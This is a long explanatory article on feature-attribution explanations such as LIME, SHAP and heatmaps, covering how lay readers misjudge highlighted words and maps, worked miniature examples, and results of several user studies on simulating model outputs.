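# Why word highlighting and heatmaps often fail lay users, and what training with examples adds

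## What highlights and heatmaps show, and how understanding is measured

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a machine-learning model's output for one input. An attribution method scores each part of the input, such as a word, a pixel or a time point on a curve, by how much it contributed to the output. Software then displays the scores as colours, producing highlights on text and heatmaps, also called saliency maps, on images or curves.

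Engineers use these displays to look for faults in a model. Lay users, people with no training in machine learning, also see them and may have to decide whether to accept a model's prediction about a review or a loan application. They need the colours to give them a correct expectation of what the model will do. This requires that the scores reflect what really drives the model, a property researchers call correctness, faithfulness or fidelity, and that the user interprets the colours correctly. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, point out that many studies measure correctness by computation, but few test whether a more correct explanation improves human understanding.

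### A classifier small enough to work by hand

A linear classifier over a bag of words ignores word order. It gives each word in its vocabulary a fixed weight, adds up the weights of the words in a text, and chooses a label by the sign of the sum. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) trained a classifier of this kind, a linear support vector machine, on reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half of their 1,600 reviews came from TripAdvisor, and half came from paid online workers who had only imagined a stay. The classifier correctly labeled 86.3% of the reviews outside its training data. "Chicago" was a strong sign of a fake, because people who invent a stay tend to name the city, while real guests name specific places.

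Here is a miniature of that classifier with invented weights. Positive weights count towards "deceptive" and negative ones towards "genuine": "Chicago" has +1.2, "my" +0.5, "very" −0.4, "on" −0.6, and every other word has zero. For the review "Very happy on my trip to Chicago" the sum is

$$1.2 + 0.5 - 0.4 - 0.6 = 0.7$$

and the output is "deceptive". Without "Chicago" the sum is −0.5 and the label flips to "genuine". Without "my" it is 0.2, and the label stays. No special method is necessary to explain this model, since a word's weight is exactly the amount by which the sum changes when the word goes.

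Highlights can show the weights in colour in two ways. Signed highlights use one hue per class, with deeper colour for larger weights. Lai and colleagues, for example, used red for deceptive and green for genuine. Unsigned highlights use a single hue and show only the size of each weight.

| Word | Weight | Signed highlight | Unsigned highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | +1.2 | dark red | dark blue |
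| on | −0.6 | medium green | medium blue |
| my | +0.5 | light red | light blue |
| very | −0.4 | pale green | pale blue |

With the signed version, a reader can estimate the sum by eye by comparing the red with the green. This means the colours can also reveal the model's answer, which complicates study design. With the unsigned version, the reader can't estimate the sum. Even if they knew the exact sizes of the four weights and that the output was "deceptive", eight combinations of plus and minus signs would still be possible. Removing "Chicago" leaves the label as "deceptive" in five of them and flips it in three. So the reader can see that "Chicago" has the most weight in the review and still not know whether removing it would change the label.

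Real displays also leave out some of the word weights. Lai and colleagues coloured only the ten words with the largest weights, but in a long review the weights of the uncoloured words can add up to more than those of the coloured ones.

### How LIME scores words when there are no weights to read

In a neural network no single number belongs to the word "Chicago"; its effect depends on the words around it. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) gets round this by experiment. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model that returns an output for an input. It deletes parts of the input, records what the model does, and fits a simple model to the records. In general form, the explanation of an input $x$ is

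$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the model, $g$ a candidate simple model, $\pi_x$ a weighting that favours inputs close to $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ the error that $g$ makes in imitating $f$ under that weighting, and $\Omega$ a penalty on complexity, such as a cap on the number of words.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard software did with a text at that time:

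1. List the $d$ distinct words of the text.
2. Draw a number $s$ between 1 and $d$ at random, pick $s$ of the words at random and delete every occurrence of them. Do this $n$ times (5,000 by default).
3. Run the model on each mutilated copy and record the output $y_i$, in classification usually the probability of one class. Record also which words survived, as $z_{ij} = 1$ if word $j$ is still there and 0 if not.
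4. Give each copy a weight that falls as more words go missing:

$$\pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s_i/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

5. Find the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \left(y_i - \beta_0 - \beta_1 z_{i1} - \dots - \beta_d z_{id}\right)^2$$

plus a small penalty on large coefficients. Each $\beta_j$ is the score of word $j$, and the largest ones become highlights.

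The bandwidth $\nu$ sets how local the explanation is. For a four-word text at the default bandwidth of 0.25, copies missing one word get a weight of 0.87, copies missing two get 0.50, copies missing three get 0.14, and the empty text gets a weight of almost zero.

LIME recovers the miniature classifier's weights almost exactly. If the four weighted words were the whole text and LIME recorded the raw sum, a copy with only "Chicago" and "my" would give 1.7, and a copy with only "on" and "very" would give −1.0. A linear formula fits all such records without error, so the regression returns +1.2, +0.5, −0.4 and −0.6, apart from the small effect of the penalty. A neural network's outputs do not fit a linear formula exactly, so LIME's coefficients are then the best linear approximation of how the model behaves on texts near this one, and that approximation may be poor.

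For images, the pieces are super-pixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME greys them out instead of deleting them. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on Google's Inception network, which had labelled a photograph of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar". The patches that counted most for that label lay on the fretboard, which makes the mistake look reasonable. But the choice of pieces limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A map of patches can't explain that label because no patch is responsible for it.

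To test whether LIME's scores are correct, Ribeiro and colleagues ran it on small models of product reviews, built so that no more than ten words mattered for any one review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. Mardaoui and Garreau later proved that for a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a word is roughly the model's weight times the word's TF-IDF value, which is high when the word is frequent in the document and rare in others. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived a similar result for linear functions on tables of numbers, and also found that poor settings can make LIME miss important features.

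The settings matter for text as well. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. In a signed display, the word would change colour even though the model and text had not changed. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. The deletions are also random, so two runs can give different results; *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) is about this kind of uncertainty. A person looking at the coloured text cannot see that it depends on the bandwidth and the random deletions.

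### Gradients, Shapley values and attention weights

LIME's scores reflect the effect of removing words, while gradient methods deal with much smaller changes. A text model first converts each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) describes gradient methods as measuring how much the embedding has to change before the output changes. In the miniature classifier, the gradient for "Chicago" is its weight, but in a neural network the gradient can be small even for a word whose deletion would greatly change the output.

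Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Let $f(S)$ be the output when the model has only the words in the set $S$. A text of $m$ words could arrive in $m!$ different orders, and the score of word $i$ is its effect on the output at the moment it arrives, averaged over all of them:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{m!}\sum_{r}\Big(f(B_r + i) - f(B_r)\Big)$$

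Here $r$ runs over the orders, $B_r$ is the set of words that come before word $i$ in order $r$, and $B_r + i$ is the same set with word $i$ added.

Suppose a sentiment model outputs 0 for an empty text, +1 for "good", 0 for "not" and −1 for "not good". Adding "good" raises the output by 1 if it comes first and lowers it by 1 if it comes after "not", so its average score is 0. Adding "not" changes nothing if it comes first and lowers the output by 2 if it comes after "good", so its average score is −1. The two scores sum to the model's output for "not good", as they should, but the heatmap leaves "good" uncoloured even though the phrase's meaning depends on it.

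*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) builds the method SHAP on this formula. A model usually cannot run with half its inputs missing, so SHAP replaces the output for a partial input with the average output given the known parts. The scores then add up exactly to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output, which LIME with its usual settings does not guarantee. For a linear model with independent features, the score reduces to $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, the weight times the distance from the average. If "Chicago" occurs in 40% of reviews, its SHAP score in the miniature example is 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, where the LIME-style deletion gave 1.2. Both numbers are valid, but SHAP compares the review with an average review, while the deletion compares it with the same review minus a word. The shade of red in a heatmap does not show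 which comparison was used.

Attention weights are a by-product of the model's computation. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, build up a representation of each word by mixing in information from other words, and attention weights are the proportions of the mix. Lai and colleagues adapted BERT, a language model from 2018, to the hotel reviews and averaged the weights that one special position in the last layer gives to each word. These weights lie between 0 and 1, so the highlights made from them are unsigned. Whether attention correctly explains anything is still disputed, which is partly why Hong and Roth (2026) left it out of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, their comparison of explanations of newer language models. They used a relative of LIME and SHAP that removes words or whole sentences and measures how a generated answer changes, since a chatbot outputs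 text rather than a label.

### One decision and the whole model

All of these scores apply to a single input. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish local interpretability, knowing the reasons for a specific decision (such as why the bank turned down this loan), from global interpretability, knowing which patterns hold in general.

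In a linear classifier, "Chicago" weighs +1.2 in every review, so a reader who learns that from one highlighted text can apply it to the next. But the review about the happy trip contains only four of the classifier's weighted words, so it does not help with a review about a small bathroom if "small" and "bathroom" have their own weights. In a non-linear model, the reader cannot safely apply even "Chicago" to another review, because the word may count for "deceptive" beside "my" and for nothing beside a street name. Ribeiro and colleagues stated that features that matter near one input may not matter overall, and the reverse. To address this, they showed people several explained cases that together cover the model's important features.

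A lay user who forms an opinion about the model from a highlighted text is drawing a global conclusion from a local explanation, usually without being warned of this.

### Measuring whether a person has understood

The most direct test of understanding is forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim specify that a prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. For example, if a real guest wrote "Very happy on my trip to Chicago" and the model labels the review deceptive, the correct prediction is "deceptive".

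The test is easy to spoil. If the explanation on the test case reveals the output, people only have to read it off. If the model is nearly always right, people can ignore it and answer the question themselves. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, guarded against both. Their participants studied 16 cases with the model's outputs, predicted the outputs for new cases, studied the same 16 cases again with explanations, and then repeated the predictions. The new cases came without explanations, and the model was wrong on half of them, so that guessing the truth earned no more than chance. Any gain between the rounds was due to the explanations. (The models were small neural networks that classified film reviews and incomes. The participants were undergraduates with a course in computer science or statistics behind them, so not quite lay users.)

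In counterfactual simulation, a person works out how changing a model's input changes its output. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, the person has to find the change, such as which word to remove so that the miniature classifier outputs "genuine". The only correct answer is "Chicago". *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) keeps this version. Hase and Bansal reversed the task because that made it easier to run at scale. They showed people an edited input and asked them to predict the model's output. One film review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", became "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". The model rated both positive. LIME had scored "funny" and "moment" as positive words, and both remained after the edit. Three of six responses were correct before people saw the explanations, and five of six were correct afterwards. From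 here on, "counterfactual simulation" means predicting the model's output for an edited input.

Studies also differ in which items they score. Hase and Bansal made people answer every item. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which studies language models' written explanations of their own answers, computes precision only over altered questions for which the explanation implies some answer. An explanation that applies to few cases can therefore score well on that measure but badly when people have to answer every item.

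Some recent work tests explanations on a language model instead of a person. In Hong and Roth's experiment, GPT-5-mini predicted how three open models of seven or eight billion parameters would answer a second question about the same passage. GPT-5-mini's exact-match accuracy changed by between −1.1 and +0.6 percentage points when the explanation was the word that most influenced the model, and rose by 9.9 to 16.9 points when it was the most influential sentence. This suggests single words carry too little context even for a capable reader, but Hong and Roth leave open how closely such results match human understanding.

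Task accuracy is how often the person gives the true answer, whatever the model outputs. It is the measure that matters if the aim is to catch fake reviews, and Lai and colleagues used it in their experiments with tutorials. But it is a weak measure of understanding, because someone who copied Lai and colleagues' classifier every time would score about 86% and might have no idea how it works. Whenever the model is wrong, the answer that counts as correct in forward simulation counts as an error in task accuracy.

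The simplest way to measure understanding is to ask people how well an explanation works. Hase and Bansal had people rate explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed "why the system thought what it did", and found no evidence that the ratings predicted whether people could correctly predict the system's output. For the film reviews, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, an interval that includes zero.

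In a study by Baer and colleagues, some people did well on one measure of understanding and badly on another. The study showed 200 online participants curves with a heatmap and asked which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. The class depended on whether the curve had an artificial peak or a valley at a certain place. For two of the four groups, the heatmap covered only 70% or 55% of the right place. These groups predicted 54.4% and 52.5% of the test curves correctly, where guessing gives 50%, and nobody in them got more than 15 out of 20. Yet 40% and 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, but only 12 of them could name the peaks and valleys when asked what the AI used. Baer and colleagues concede that some of the other 11 may have known the pattern but lacked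 the words for it, since a wiggle in an unlabelled curve is hard to describe.

### Two meanings of "training example"

In this research, "training" can refer to models or to people. A model's training data are the cases from which it learnt its weights. A teaching example is a case that a person studies to learn something, and it may or may not come from the model's training data. In Lai and colleagues' tutorials, people learnt from ten reviews in the classifier's training set. Hase and Bansal used validation cases, which had not shaped the model's weights. Baer and colleagues gave each participant 20 "training trials" in a study that used a rule instead of a trained model.

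Models tend to make fewer mistakes on their training data than on new cases, so a person whose teaching examples all come from the training data may conclude that the model is more reliable than it is. Lai and colleagues raise this as a weakness of their own approach, because the model may behave differently in a tutorial than on the reviews people see afterwards.

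## How readers misjudge the importance that colours display

Even if every attribution score is correct, the reader still has to judge from a shade of red how much the word counted. Schuff and colleagues studied this step on its own in 2022 and found that lay users judge the same shade differently depending on the word under it, the other colours in the sentence and how many highlighted sentences they have already seen.

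### Rating words with random colours

Schuff and colleagues told 50 crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk that an AI was classifying the sentiment of reviews. Each worker saw 150 short review sentences with unsigned highlights, from white to full red. The worker rated how important one randomly chosen word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). This gave 7,500 ratings, but the researchers excluded 58 from the analysis because the word was very long or the answer took a minute or more.

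Software coloured each word according to a random score, drawn anew for each worker, instead of using a model. A real sentiment model would usually colour "wonderful" dark red, so nobody could tell whether a high rating came from the colour or the word. Random scoring makes the word as likely to be pale as dark, so any pattern in the ratings that colour cannot explain must come from the reader. Random colours often look senseless, but correct ones can too, because a model's reasons need not make sense to people.

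Schuff and colleagues looked for things that changed the rating when the shade stayed the same, because they could not count errors without a correct rating for each shade.

### What the statistical model separates

Comparing average ratings of long and short words would not be enough. Long words might also be rarer or carry stronger sentiment, and some workers give high ratings to everything. Schuff and colleagues therefore fitted a generalized additive mixed model (GAMM), which describes each rating as a sum of separate contributions:

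$$\eta = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + b_{\text{worker}} + b_{\text{sentence}}$$

The fitting procedure estimates the shape of each curve $f$ from the data. A penalty on complexity flattens the curve of any factor that does not help predict the ratings. The $b$ terms account for differences between individual workers and between individual sentences. Further terms allow workers to differ in how strongly they react to colour and allow pairs of factors to interact. The curve for word length then shows how ratings change with length when colour and everything else in the formula stay fixed.

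The sum $\eta$ is a position on a hidden scale, which six thresholds divide into the seven possible ratings. In this study the thresholds were −1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.1 and 9.22. A word at 4.0 would most likely get a rating of 4, and one rating step corresponds to about two units on the scale.

### Which properties changed the ratings

Colour affected workers' ratings far more than any other factor, and its curve covered by far the widest range of the hidden scale. The evidence for an effect was also strongest for colour. Its F statistic, which grows with the evidence that a curve is not flat, was 729, while no other factor's exceeded 4.5. Most workers were clearly reading the colours, though the other factors shifted their ratings a little.

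Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues attributed the rise to the size of the coloured area. The text was in a monospaced font, so an eight-letter word had four times as much red as a two-letter word. They had no full explanation for the fall. In the hotel review from the previous section, "Chicago" would seem somewhat more important than "on" even if both had the same shade.

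Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. Schuff and colleagues suggest that the greater number of shades in a longer sentence makes readers less willing to call any one of them the maximum. Ratings also depended on saliency rank, which is a word's place when the words of its sentence are ordered from darkest to palest. A word with the same shade got a lower rating if its neighbours were darker. One worker rated "Absolutely" in "Absolutely amazing job!" a 3 because it was the third darkest of four shades, a rule that would give the darkest word a 1. Judging shades against each other is reasonable when readers have no fixed reference for full importance, but it means that they cannot safely compare words across two texts.

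Ratings also rose gradually during the session and were still rising at the 150th sentence. Schuff and colleagues suspect that workers rated cautiously at first to leave room for stronger colours later. The researchers had left out a practice phase so that such changes would show.

Although the colours were random, workers rated strongly negative and strongly positive words higher than mild ones in the same shade, which suggests that they partly substituted their own judgement of what matters in a review. Some workers also treated very light red as no colour at all. One rated a faintly coloured full stop 1 because it had "no color code around it at all".

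### Which effects recurred

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, German sentences and a supposed fact-checking AI, again with random scores. A third study, with 60 new participants and English reviews, used integrated gradients to get scores from a real sentiment model. This method adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the actual one. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested most of the same factors on English Wikipedia sentences. It used random scores for 64 people and SHAP values from BART, a transformer language model, for 36.

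| Factor | English reviews, random | German, random | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Position in session | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Saliency rank | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Sentiment | yes | not tested | no | not reported | not reported |
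| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Position in sentence | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

In the table, "yes" means a statistically significant effect. The entry for capital letters in the SHAP study is "no" because the 2023 paper's detailed results appear to give p = 0.71, although its text reports an effect.

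Only word length affected ratings in all five studies, though the shape of its effect varied. In German, where words are longer, the curve levelled off at about 15 letters instead of falling after eight. The session effect recurred in four studies, and in the German one it stopped growing about halfway through. The absence of some effects in the integrated-gradients study is weaker evidence against them than it looks. Sentiment was close to significant (p = 0.063), and each person saw only 50 sentences with ordinary highlights, giving 3,000 ratings compared with 7,500 in the first study.

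In German, a word entirely in capitals scored 1.9 units higher on the hidden scale than a lower-case word. This is roughly one step on the seven-point scale, though the margin of error is wide. A capital first letter added 0.4 units, about a quarter of a step.

Colour's lead over the other factors was much narrower with SHAP scores. Colour had an F statistic of 19, against 6.5 for position in the session and 4.4 for word length. The smaller sample must account for part of this narrowing. SHAP values were also not spread evenly over the colour range, as the random scores were, and readers' biases may have more influence when most words have similar shades.

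### Neighbouring words

Most highlights score single words, although people read in phrases. One worker in the 2022 study was asked to rate the importance of "it" in "took care of it". The worker objected that "it" means nothing outside the phrase, but concluded that the AI must be judging the word by itself because the blanks between the words had no colour. Jacovi and colleagues asked whether the colour of "New" changes how important "York" seems.

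The researchers kept the rating task and added to the GAMM the difference in score between the rated word and each of its neighbours. They analysed left and right neighbours separately, and also separated pairs that form a phrase from pairs that do not. A pair counted as a phrase if it formed a grammatical unit and ranked in the top eighth on a measure of how strongly words go together, calculated from Wikipedia. "Ice hockey" and "New Zealand" both qualify. "Is a" is very common but does not qualify because it is not a grammatical unit.

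When the scores were random, unrelated neighbours on either side produced a contrast effect, in which readers rated a word as less important beside a dark neighbour and more important beside a pale one. A left neighbour from the same phrase had the opposite effect, which Jacovi and colleagues call assimilation. For example, readers rated "York" as more important when "New" was darker, provided that the colour of "York" was of medium strength. A right neighbour from the same phrase had no significant effect.

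The pattern was different with SHAP scores, where only right neighbours from the same phrase had a significant effect. They caused assimilation when the rated word was pale and contrast when its colour was of medium strength. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that the pattern differed because the SHAP values of adjacent words depend on each other. They also cite a psychological explanation, in which attention to the whole leads to assimilation and attention to details leads to contrast, but this fits the results for random scores better than those for SHAP scores. It seems safe to say that phrases matter and that left and right neighbours have different effects, but the direction of each effect in a real display remains uncertain.

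These effects are small. In the random-score study, the three significant neighbour terms had F statistics between 0.5 and 1.5, compared with 581 for the word's own colour, and two of their p values (0.038 and 0.049) were just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The pattern still held when Jacovi and colleagues changed the definition of a phrase. They present the result as proof that the influence exists for English text and crowdworkers, and question whether software should keep colouring text word by word.

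### Correcting the colours

If a GAMM can predict which words will seem too important, software can make those words paler in advance. Schuff and colleagues built such a correction from the GAMM of their first English study. Let $u(s, x)$ be the predicted importance of a word with colour strength $s$ and properties $x$ (its length, its sentence's length and so on), averaged over all 7,500 pairs of a worker and a sentence. The predicted bias is

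$$b = u(s_{\text{now}}, x) - u(s_{\text{orig}}, x_{\text{ref}})$$

where $s_{\text{orig}}$ is the original score, $s_{\text{now}}$ the current colour strength and $x_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference word. The procedure then works as follows:

1. Start with $s_{\text{now}} = s_{\text{orig}}$ for every word.
2. Take one word and calculate $b$. If it is positive, make the word slightly paler, and if it is negative, slightly darker.
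3. Go on to the next word. Each change can alter the saliency rank of the others, so one pass is not enough.
4. Repeat the passes with smaller and smaller steps.

Suppose two words both have a score of 0.6, and the GAMM predicts a perceived importance of 3.6 for the long word, 3.0 for the short word and 3.3 for the reference word (these numbers are invented). The long word's bias is +0.3 and the short word's is −0.3, so the correction makes the long word paler and the short word darker. The two should then seem equally important, but their colours no longer match, so a reader who carefully compared the shades or checked them against a legend would be misled.

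In the published examples, the procedure removed between 76% and 100% of the bias, but this is only the bias that the GAMM itself predicts. The reference word is also odd because it is 24.6 letters long, although Schuff and colleagues had excluded words of 20 letters or more when they fitted the GAMM. They chose it because its predicted importance was the median of 10,001 random candidates.

### Replacing colours with bars

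Their other remedy was to draw a bar chart next to the text, with one bar per word. All bars have the same width, so a word's length does not affect the size of its bar. The top and bottom of the chart also give readers fixed reference points for full and zero importance, which a shade of red does not.

The 60 participants in the integrated-gradients study saw 50 sentences in each of the three displays. The smaller a p value below, the more clearly the ratings depended on that factor.

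| Factor | Ordinary colours | Corrected colours | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | <0.0001 | 0.021 | 0.38 |
| Position in session | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.025 |
| Sentence length | 0.23 | <0.0001 | 0.90 |
| Saliency rank | 0.0002 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| Sentiment | 0.063 | 0.002 | 0.051 |
| Word frequency | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |

Bars removed the effect of word length, as intended, but not the effect of saliency rank, which Schuff and colleagues had expected them to remove. Readers therefore still compared words with each other, even with a fixed top and bottom for reference. Ratings were also lower overall with bars, by a third to a half of a step.

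The case for corrected colours is weaker. Ratings did not drift significantly during the session with either ordinary or corrected colours in this study, although Schuff and colleagues count the lack of drift with corrected colours as a success. Word length still affected ratings, but the effect had a different shape. Sentence length and sentiment also affected them, though neither effect was significant with ordinary colours. Corrected colours raised ratings overall by more than half a step, which suggests that the reference word was less neutral than intended. The correction was fitted to one group of readers and random scores, and it apparently did not carry over well to new readers and real scores.

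People may also dislike bars. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts classify 200 research abstracts each, with attention weights from XLNet, a transformer from 2019. The weights appeared as background colour, text brightness or a bar under each word. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the usefulness of the highlighted words at 2.6 out of 5 with background colour and 1.75 with bars, and bars also scored highest for frustration. Five experts are very few, and the study measured how helpful the displays seemed, not how accurately anyone read them. None of the displays did well, so the weights themselves may have been of little use.

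*Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) deals with marking biased language in news rather than explaining models, but it reviews earlier work on such displays. According to that work, bars that summarise a whole text show amounts accurately but are hard to interpret without reference points. The effect of highlights depends on how many there are and how strongly they stand out.

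### The same problem in images

On an image, the designer also decides which scores get a colour and how finely to grade them. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed 90 people attribution maps from ResNet-50, an image classifier. One group saw heatmaps, another saw contour lines, and a third saw masks that show or hide each part of the image. For every image, people viewed nine versions of one map, with different cut-offs or colour ranges, and selected those that captured the object well.

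When a map overlapped poorly with the object, the type of display made little difference. As the overlap improved, people accepted more heatmaps and contours than masks. For each increase of 0.5 in the overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, people accepted about four more versions out of nine for heatmaps and about two more for masks. One participant accepted six heatmaps of a polar bear, apparently ignoring the dimmer patches around the animal, while another who saw masks of the same map accepted three. People were also more willing to accept maps that spilled over the edges of the object than maps that covered too little of it.

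*See What I Mean?* (2025) reports a user study of heatmaps in which the colour scale significantly affected how visually impaired people interacted with the explanations.

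## Why a highlighted location does not reveal the model's rule

A reader who interprets every shade correctly knows which parts of an input affected the model's output and roughly how much. To predict the model's next output, the reader also needs to know the rule that turns those parts into a label, and different rules can produce the same colours.

### Two models with the same highlights

Suppose two models look for fake hotel reviews. Model A labels a review deceptive if it names the city, and Model B does so if it names the city but no street. Both label "Very happy on my trip to Chicago" deceptive.

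LIME only deletes words, so it never adds a street to this review, and both models label a copy "deceptive" if it still contains "Chicago" and "genuine" if it does not. Given the same random deletions, the regression returns the same scores for both models, with a high score for "Chicago" and almost zero for every other word. This is true of every review without a street, so a reader could study a hundred of them and still not know which model was used.

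The two models disagree when a review names a street. Model A labels "We loved Chicago and our room on Oak Street" deceptive, while model B labels it genuine. A reader who has seen only reviews without street names would probably predict "deceptive" for both models. A teacher who knows the rule can deliberately choose a review with a street name to show the difference, which is the idea behind machine teaching.

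SHAP fills gaps with values from other reviews instead of deleting words, so it can detect B's second condition. Suppose 40% of reviews name the city and 30% name a street, independently of each other, and count "deceptive" as 1 and "genuine" as 0. Model B's average output is then 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. It is 0.7 for reviews that name the city, 0.4 for reviews without a street, and 1 for reviews that name the city and no street. Averaging over the two orders in which these facts can arrive gives

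$$\phi_{\text{city}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.7-0.28)+(1-0.4)\big] = 0.51$$

$$\phi_{\text{no street}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.4-0.28)+(1-0.7)\big] = 0.21$$

For model A, the two scores are 0.6 and 0. If the review were a row in a table with a column "names a street", software could colour the "no" in that column. But highlighting can't show the 0.21 because the text has no word for the missing street name. The only difference a reader could see is that "Chicago" is slightly paler for model B.

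### Features that count by being absent

Trained networks also rely on absent features. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to separate images with a green pixel from images without one. Every image also had 8 to 12 pixels of other colours, which did not help to tell the classes apart. For an image without a green pixel, a heatmap made with integrated gradients highlighted only those other pixels. The label depended on the green pixel's absence, which the heatmap could not show because a missing pixel has no location to highlight.

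As a remedy, Hesse and colleagues propose computing the score for "no green pixel" on an image that does contain one. The green pixel then appears with a negative score. This is the same step as showing the reader of hotel reviews a review that mentions a street. The remedy requires more heatmaps, and a negative score alone does not prove that the model uses the pixel's absence, because attribution scores can be noisy.

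Standard image classifiers seem to use the absence of features too. Hesse and colleagues took the images that most strongly activated each neuron in the last layer before the output and pasted a small patch into a corner. In VGG19, an older image network, a random patch lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68, while a patch chosen to suppress the neuron lowered it to 0.94. Many of the suppressing patches came from similar classes, so a neuron that helps to recognise one dog breed, for example, may respond less when features of another breed are present.

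A heatmap that doesn't show when a model relies on a missing feature can make a faulty model look sound. In another experiment, Hesse and colleagues added a coloured patch to every photograph of a benign skin lesion in a training set. They penalised one network during training whenever its heatmaps for "benign" put weight on the patch. The share of attribution inside the patch fell from 0.40 to 0.08, which suggested that the network barely used it. The network correctly labelled 88% of malignant lesions without a patch, but only 17% when the researchers added one. It had apparently learnt to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. When the penalty also covered the scores for "malignant" on benign images, accuracy on malignant lesions with the patch rose from 17% to 43%.

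Highlighting a word does not show why it affects the model's prediction. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) summarises proofs that LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and other popular methods give non-zero scores to suppressor variables. These are features that have no statistical association with what the model predicts but help it correct for something else.

Suppose fake and genuine reviews are equally long, and longer reviews of both kinds mention the city more often. A classifier that counts "Chicago" as evidence of a fake review can then improve by correcting slightly for length, for example by giving "the" a negative weight. Signed highlights would colour "the" green, for genuine. This describes the model correctly, but a reader might wrongly conclude that real guests write "the" more often. Participants in Lai and colleagues' study also asked why particular words counted.

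### Learning a rule from heatmaps and feedback

The 2026 study by Baer and colleagues tested whether people can work out a model's rule from a highlighted location. A simulated AI classified curves by an added peak or valley. Each curve was a 200-point random walk with this shape, 30 points wide, added to it. The random walk had its own peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to find without help.

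A fully correct heatmap marked where the added shape was. The shape's position was random and unrelated to the class, so people could not tell the class from the colours alone. They had to look at the highlighted part of the curve and work out that the shape there decided the class.

The 200 participants, recruited on the online platform Prolific, all had at least a bachelor's degree. The group counts add up to 66 who reported a technical background, so not all were lay users. Each person saw heatmaps of only one level of correctness. For the lower levels, the researchers shifted the highlighted region left or right at random until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the added shape. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike. Participants first predicted the class of 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each one, then predicted 20 more without feedback. The accuracies below are for the second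 set, where guessing gives .500.

| Correctness of heatmap | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Baer and colleagues treated a drop in accuracy of .10, or two more errors in 20 curves, as large enough to matter. Compared with fully correct heatmaps, accuracy was .146 lower when heatmaps were 70% correct and .165 lower when they were 55% correct, and both differences were significant. The .019 drop between 70% and 55% was not significant, and a second test ruled out a drop of .10 or more. The researchers interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further errors in the heatmap do no more harm.

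The flat stretch may simply have occurred because people were already close to guessing at 70% correctness. Another fall of .10 would have taken them below chance. The estimated falls from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were similar, at .066 and .081. The results therefore fit a steady decline that stops at chance about as well as they fit a threshold.

The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of .148 to a gain of .017, so it included both no loss and a loss well above .10. The estimate was imprecise because scores varied widely in both groups. The study therefore does not show that 85% is good enough. Baer and colleagues consider gaps of this size plausible between real attribution methods, so whether 85% is enough matters when choosing a method.

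### Two clusters of participants

Few of the people who saw fully correct heatmaps scored near the group's average of .690. Their scores formed two clusters, one high and one near chance. If the 23 people with at least 16 correct predictions had averaged 92% and the other 28 had guessed, the group mean would have been about 69%.

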